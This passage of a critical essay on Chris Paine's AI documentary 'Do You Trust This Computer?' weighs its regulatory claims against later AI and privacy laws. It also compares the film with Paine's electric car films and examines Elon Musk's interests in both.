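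His example of the weapons pledge is also less convincing now. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a promise not to take part in making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. By Paine's count, 160 companies and 2,400 individuals signed it. In the text, which DV Hardware reprinted, the signatories call on governments to pass laws against these weapons and say they are binding themselves because such laws are "currently being absent". There is still no such law at the international level. The pledge has no inspectors or penalties, and it does not bind the arms manufacturers and defence ministries that never signed.

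The pledge doesn't clearly bind those who signed it, either. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed in 2018 and announced Google's new principles with another executive in 2025. Musk signed too, and his company xAI has since accepted a Pentagon contract allowing "all lawful use". Neither man has necessarily broken his word, since the pledge covers only lethal autonomous weapons and armies use AI for many other purposes. But a company that supplies a general-purpose model for secret work may be unable to tell whether it is keeping the pledge.

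California's privacy law has done much better. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents the right to learn what data a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Paine wrote that the state approved it despite pressure from very well-financed technology companies. That is only partly right, because many companies disliked the bill but preferred it to a stricter ballot measure, which would have been harder for legislators to amend. Public pressure did matter, because Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to make a vote on that measure a credible threat. He withdrew it when the legislature passed the bill.

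A regulator with money and staff now enforces the law. In 2025 and 2026 it settled cases with Honda for $632,500 and PlayOn Sports for $1.1 million, among others, according to InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement*. Those sums are small for a carmaker, and none of the four companies InfoLawGroup lists is one of the technology giants Paine had in mind. The newer rules may matter more. JD Supra's *California Privacy in 2026* explains that a state platform for asking data brokers to delete personal information opened on 1 January 2026. Brokers must process the requests in 45-day cycles, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). These deletions are relevant to Paine's worry about the NSA, because American agencies can lawfully buy data from brokers and analyse it with AI. The regulator is also investigating cases jointly with Colorado and Connecticut. CalPrivacy's *Annual Report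 2025* says that California's standards often become the national default, though the agency is describing its own work.

Governments have also begun to regulate AI itself. The film's closing caption, quoted in Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing*, calls AI a multibillion-dollar industry "with almost no regulations", which is no longer true. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. From January 2027, Californian businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions will have further duties, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). None of these measures requires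 a company to get a licence before trying to build AGI, so they meet only part of what Paine asked for.

### The complaint about missing solutions

Vice's reviewer wondered why Paine had not asked the industry leaders in his film how regulation could work, or what their own companies were doing to prevent the future they described. The reviewer called the film a superficial montage of soundbites and complained, for example, that Paine showed Rana el Kaliouby teaching schoolchildren about emotion recognition without mentioning that her company was developing it to target consumers. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* recommended the film as a lively introduction, but found it "breezy to a fault" and said that anyone who already followed the subject would learn little. The film has 26 people in 78 minutes, so they could average three minutes each at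 most, even without the archive footage and film clips.

Paine answered the complaint about solutions when he spoke to McMahon, saying that "filmmakers don't have all the answers" and that he believed in audiences "being able to do their own work" after a credible, well-told story. This is a fair defence of a film meant to alert people. A director who had spent three years on AI would not necessarily know how to write a treaty, and a confident list of remedies might have made the film less credible.

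It does not answer Vice, however. Even without answers of his own, Paine could have put the question to people who might have had them, since he interviewed some of the most powerful people in the industry. Hearing Musk or Andrew Ng explain which rules they would accept would also have made audiences' own work easier. Paine's remark about a series, made at a screening, suggests that he partly agreed with his critics about the film's depth, though the Katherants blogger who reported it had liked the "bite-sized introduction".

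## How he compared AI with the electric car

Before he turned to AI, Paine had spent most of a decade on a technology he wanted people to have sooner. *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006) is about the EV1, an electric two-seater that General Motors leased to drivers in the 1990s, mainly in southern California. In 1990 California's air regulator had required the big carmakers to offer cars without exhaust emissions. The carmakers fought the rule, the federal government joined their lawsuit in 2002, and the regulator gave way in 2003. GM took back its cars and crushed nearly all of them. Paine both wrote and directed this film, so its argument is his own in a way the AI film's is not.

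He told the story as a murder mystery with seven suspects: consumers, batteries, oil companies, carmakers, the federal government, the Californian regulator and the hydrogen fuel cell. He cleared only the batteries. In electrive's *Chris Paine, filmmaker, about the rebirth of electric cars* (2014), he said there had been at least a dozen reasons, but that a film covering them all would have lost a general audience. The reasons he left out included the press, corporate lawyers, low petrol prices and fear of change.

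GM said that too few people had wanted the EV1. Paine partly agreed, since he had found consumers guilty too, but he told Graff (2006), in *An Interview With Chris Paine, Director of Who Killed the Electric Car*, that most people had never heard of the car and that those who had could rarely get one. While making the sequel, he blamed all the carmakers for attacking California's rules (GOOD, *The Electric Car Rides Again*). Without that attack, he said, hundreds of thousands of plug-in cars would "arguably" have been on the road.

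*Another Wrong Turn for Chris Paine* (Patton, 2011) compared the first film's grasp of reality to that of *The X-Files*. That is too harsh, because the fight over the rule and the crushing of the cars are documented. Paine's estimate of what would otherwise have happened is much less certain, since it assumes that many people would have bought a car with a range of about 100 miles. He also exaggerated when he told the environmental website Inhabitat in 2011 that about 5,000 electric cars "were all rounded up and destroyed", since he had told GOOD that he was still driving one of that generation, a Toyota RAV4 EV.

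*Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011) follows four men over three years: Bob Lutz of GM, Carlos Ghosn of Nissan, Elon Musk of Tesla, and Greg "Gadget" Abbott, who converted cars in his own workshop. In Independent Lens' *The Resurrection of the Electric Car Film Franchise* (2012), Paine explained that the first film was about vested interests destroying an innovation and the need to fight them from outside, while the second was about people bringing the innovation to market from within the system. He wanted the second film to inspire "hope instead of anger". That became harder when markets collapsed in late 2008, and for a while the editors called the film *Curse of the Electric Car*.

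Lutz seems to have impressed him most. Paine told Ceaser (2011), in *Revenge of the Electric Car*, that Lutz was a cigar-smoking Hummer builder and "not my kind of guy", but that he had come to like him. If a man like that could change a company like GM, he said, "you should never count anybody out". According to ITVS's *Discussion Guide* to the film, Lutz had tried and failed to get GM to build another electric car until Tesla, then a start-up, brought out a sporty one.

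Paine did not think that the carmakers had become more ethical. "Carlos is not an environmentalist," he said of Ghosn in CleanTechnica's *Revenge of The Electric Car*. "He's about the spreadsheet and the numbers." He also thought that the market needed government help. He had told Graff that government was the most important player and that "corporations won't lead this". Five years later he still wanted government to lead, and he gave the example of his own Nissan Leaf, which listed at $32,000 and cost him about $24,000 after tax credits.

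By 2014 he was more confident about electric cars, telling electrive that this time the cat was out of the bag "and it is not climbing back in". In Straight Arrow News' *‘Revenge of the Electric Car’ director Chris Paine* (2023), he said that all car companies were now "really all in". That was premature for the United States. In 2025 Congress ended the federal tax credit for electric cars and voted to block California's newer sales rule, and American carmakers cut back their plans. His earlier view that the industry would not lead without government has held up better.

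### The comparisons he made himself

Paine compared cars and AI only briefly. In the director's statement, he contrasted his hopeful earlier films with this one about technology's "shadow side". The contrast fits the second car film better than the first, which was an angry film about a crime. But the first film blamed the companies and not the car, whereas in the AI film the technology itself may also be to blame. The Los Angeles Times reviewer noticed a similar shift, calling the AI film "far more skeptical about technological progress".

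The statement ends with what Paine calls one of the oldest truths about technology, that "with our greatest advances come the greatest risks". He made a film about AI's drawbacks, but he had treated the electric car's drawbacks as objections to answer. When Graff raised the pollution from coal-fired power stations, Paine agreed that it was a concern but said that an electric car halved carbon dioxide emissions even on the American grid, which was 55% coal.

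Paine told The Pitt News in 2019 that he generally made films "about technology and the environment", and listed electric cars, bicycles, motorcycle racing and science fiction. The AI film is about technology, but its director's statement leaves out the environment. The statement covers elections, surveillance, games, jobs, weapons and medicine, but not the electricity that computers use. Paine had championed the electric car, and when he explained what AI is, one of his examples of a simple AI was the autopilot in "a self-driving Tesla", a type of system that he did not want making people's final decisions.

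When McMahon asked Paine in December 2018 whether anything had changed since *Who Killed the Electric Car?*, Paine said that fossil-fuel forces were still slowing things down but that electric cars were back "in such a great way", thanks to public and private pressure and "personal leaders". He added that the cars were better to drive. Earlier in the interview, he had recommended awareness, education and personal action against the dangers of AI, and warned against "sitting on the sidelines". Both answers involve public pressure, but McMahon asked about the subjects separately and Paine did not connect them.

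The 37-minute podcast episode from In the Naad covers both cars and AI. Its published description includes the question of whether technology can serve the imagination and make the world "feel more human, not less". According to the description, Paine belonged to the original Burning Man organization. The wording is the programme's, and the description does not attribute any particular comparison to Paine.

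### A parallel he never spelled out

A fuller parallel can be inferred from Paine's interviews, although he never set it out. In the car films a powerful industry holds back a technology he likes, while in the AI film powerful companies and governments push ahead with one he fears. His view of who should decide about the technology stayed the same, and both times he looked to government and an aroused public to put things right. He told Inhabitat that his first film was about governments that fail to regulate and "give in to monopolies", which is close to his later complaint that a few men at Google and Facebook run AI. His wish to see artists and philosophers take jobs in technology companies also resembles the lesson he drew from Lutz, that a company can change from the inside.

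The parallel fails in some important ways. One company breaking ranks was enough to bring the electric car back. Tesla built its sports car, which embarrassed GM into competing, and their race gave drivers what Paine wanted. With autonomous weapons or a dangerous AGI, one company or country breaking ranks is the problem, and a race makes it worse. California could do a great deal for electric cars by itself because carmakers wanted to sell there, but it can do far less to stop another country's army from building a weapon.

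Financial incentives also favoured the outcome Paine wanted for cars. He told electrive that the electric car returned partly because petrol became more expensive and lithium batteries became cheaper. Ghosn had a financial reason to build the Leaf, so he did not have to be an environmentalist. Restraint in AI offers no comparable product to sell. A company that decides against building a powerful system loses the income from it, and a rival may build it anyway.

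Public pressure did not save the EV1. Its drivers offered $1.9 million for the last 78 cars, held in Burbank, and several activists were arrested trying to block the transporters, but GM crushed the cars anyway. The protesters may have helped to create the later market, and Paine's film made their case widely known, but the electric car returned when companies saw a profit in it. This history gives only modest support to his hopes for public outcry over AI.

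People also have less choice about AI than about electric cars. Someone who dislikes electric cars can buy a petrol one, but nobody can opt out of another country's weapons or of a camera that recognizes faces in the street. The difference is one of degree, since people who don't drive still breathe exhaust fumes, and Paine had no choice when the company repossessed his electric car. Still, customers can influence a carmaker by what they buy, and they have no such influence over a defence ministry.

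Paine wanted people who were nervous about electric cars to take a test drive and find out for themselves. "Right now it's all theories and talk shows," he complained to Inhabitat. A test drive is useful because most of what worries a car buyer, such as range or acceleration, shows up on the road. The same advice would be poor for AI, because a person can use a helpful program every day without learning what the company does with the data or what an army does with similar software. Paine himself said he loved his computer but didn't trust it.

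An AI enthusiast could turn Paine's older arguments against him. He had partly blamed fear of change for the electric car's demise, and in 2023 he was still complaining to Straight Arrow News about the "fear and misinformation and doubt" that meet any big change. The enthusiast could ask why fear of AI is any wiser than fear of batteries. Paine's best reply would be that mistakes about electric cars could be reversed. If the cars had disappointed buyers, people could have gone back to petrol, and after the cars were crushed, mass-market electric models were on sale again within a decade. An attack on a city by a swarm of autonomous weapons could not be undone. It is also hard to suppress a technology once it has been released, which helped electric cars but is dangerous with weapons software.

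### Musk in both stories

Musk connects AI and the electric car more directly than any argument Paine made. Paine told GOOD that he had put a Tesla in his first film and that the producer then "put me up to buying one". The purchase became part of the sequel. While filming at Tesla, he came across a Roadster awaiting repairs for a serious defect and saw from its identification number that it was the one he had ordered. He told Inhabitat that Musk "delivers perhaps the best line in the film" when he realizes whose car it is. By then Paine also owned a Leaf and a Chevrolet Volt, so he was a customer of all three manufacturers he had filmed.

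The two men promoted the sequel together. They sat on a panel with Ghosn after its premiere at the Tribeca Film Festival in April 2011, and they discussed it on New York public radio that October, according to WNYC's *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011). Musk later recommended the film on Twitter. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Recommends You Watch This Movie* (2019) says the first film had a profound impact on him, though the article came from EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories.

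Paine commented most fully on Musk in 2014, when he told electrive that Musk was "a mad genius, who is also very sane", and a master of technology, financing, design and "sometimes even the press". He called Musk Tesla's "one key ingredient", but thought the company had enough momentum to survive if he left as chief executive. Two years earlier, Paine had told Independent Lens that Musk and the film's other subjects were almost the same in real life as on screen.

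Paine had known Musk for years as a subject and a customer when Musk appeared in the AI film and then paid for its free weekend. Musk also had more at stake in AI than most of the cast. According to GeekWire's *Elon Musk in "Do You Trust This Computer?"*, he singled out Google's DeepMind as a danger and argued that people should link their brains to computers to keep up with the machines. He may well have believed this, but he had co-founded OpenAI, a competitor of DeepMind, and another of his companies, Neuralink, was developing brain links. He had left OpenAI's board shortly before the film's release because, OpenAI said, Tesla's growing work on AI might create a conflict of interest.

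Paine acknowledged that Musk had an interest in AI. "Elon, of course, uses AI in his cars and rockets," he told The Pitt News, adding that interviewees like him had "a lot of vested interest in seeing that the technology be beneficial". In 2012 Paine had used "vested interests" for the companies that destroy innovations, but here he used the phrase almost as a compliment. A carmaker that uses AI has a reason to want it to work safely, but also to want customers to think it safe and regulators to focus on someone else. Paine didn't mention those other motives, OpenAI, Neuralink or the free weekend in that answer.

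He had been less generous to GM. In 2006 he told Graff that hydrogen fuel cells were "a boondoggle", which carmakers liked because they brought in federal money and kept the companies "from having to do anything now". One could ask similar questions about Musk's brain implant, a distant remedy he offered while selling cars with AI in them. Paine may have had good reasons to trust Musk more than GM, which had crushed its electric cars while Musk was building them, but being right about electric cars did not make Musk disinterested about AI.

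After the AI film, Paine credited Tesla but said little about Musk, its head. He told McMahon that the company was "no small piece" of the electric car's return, and in 2023 he spoke to Straight Arrow News about "the rise of Tesla" without mentioning Musk. Musk founded xAI that same year to build his own large AI models, so he arguably belongs with the five guys at Google.
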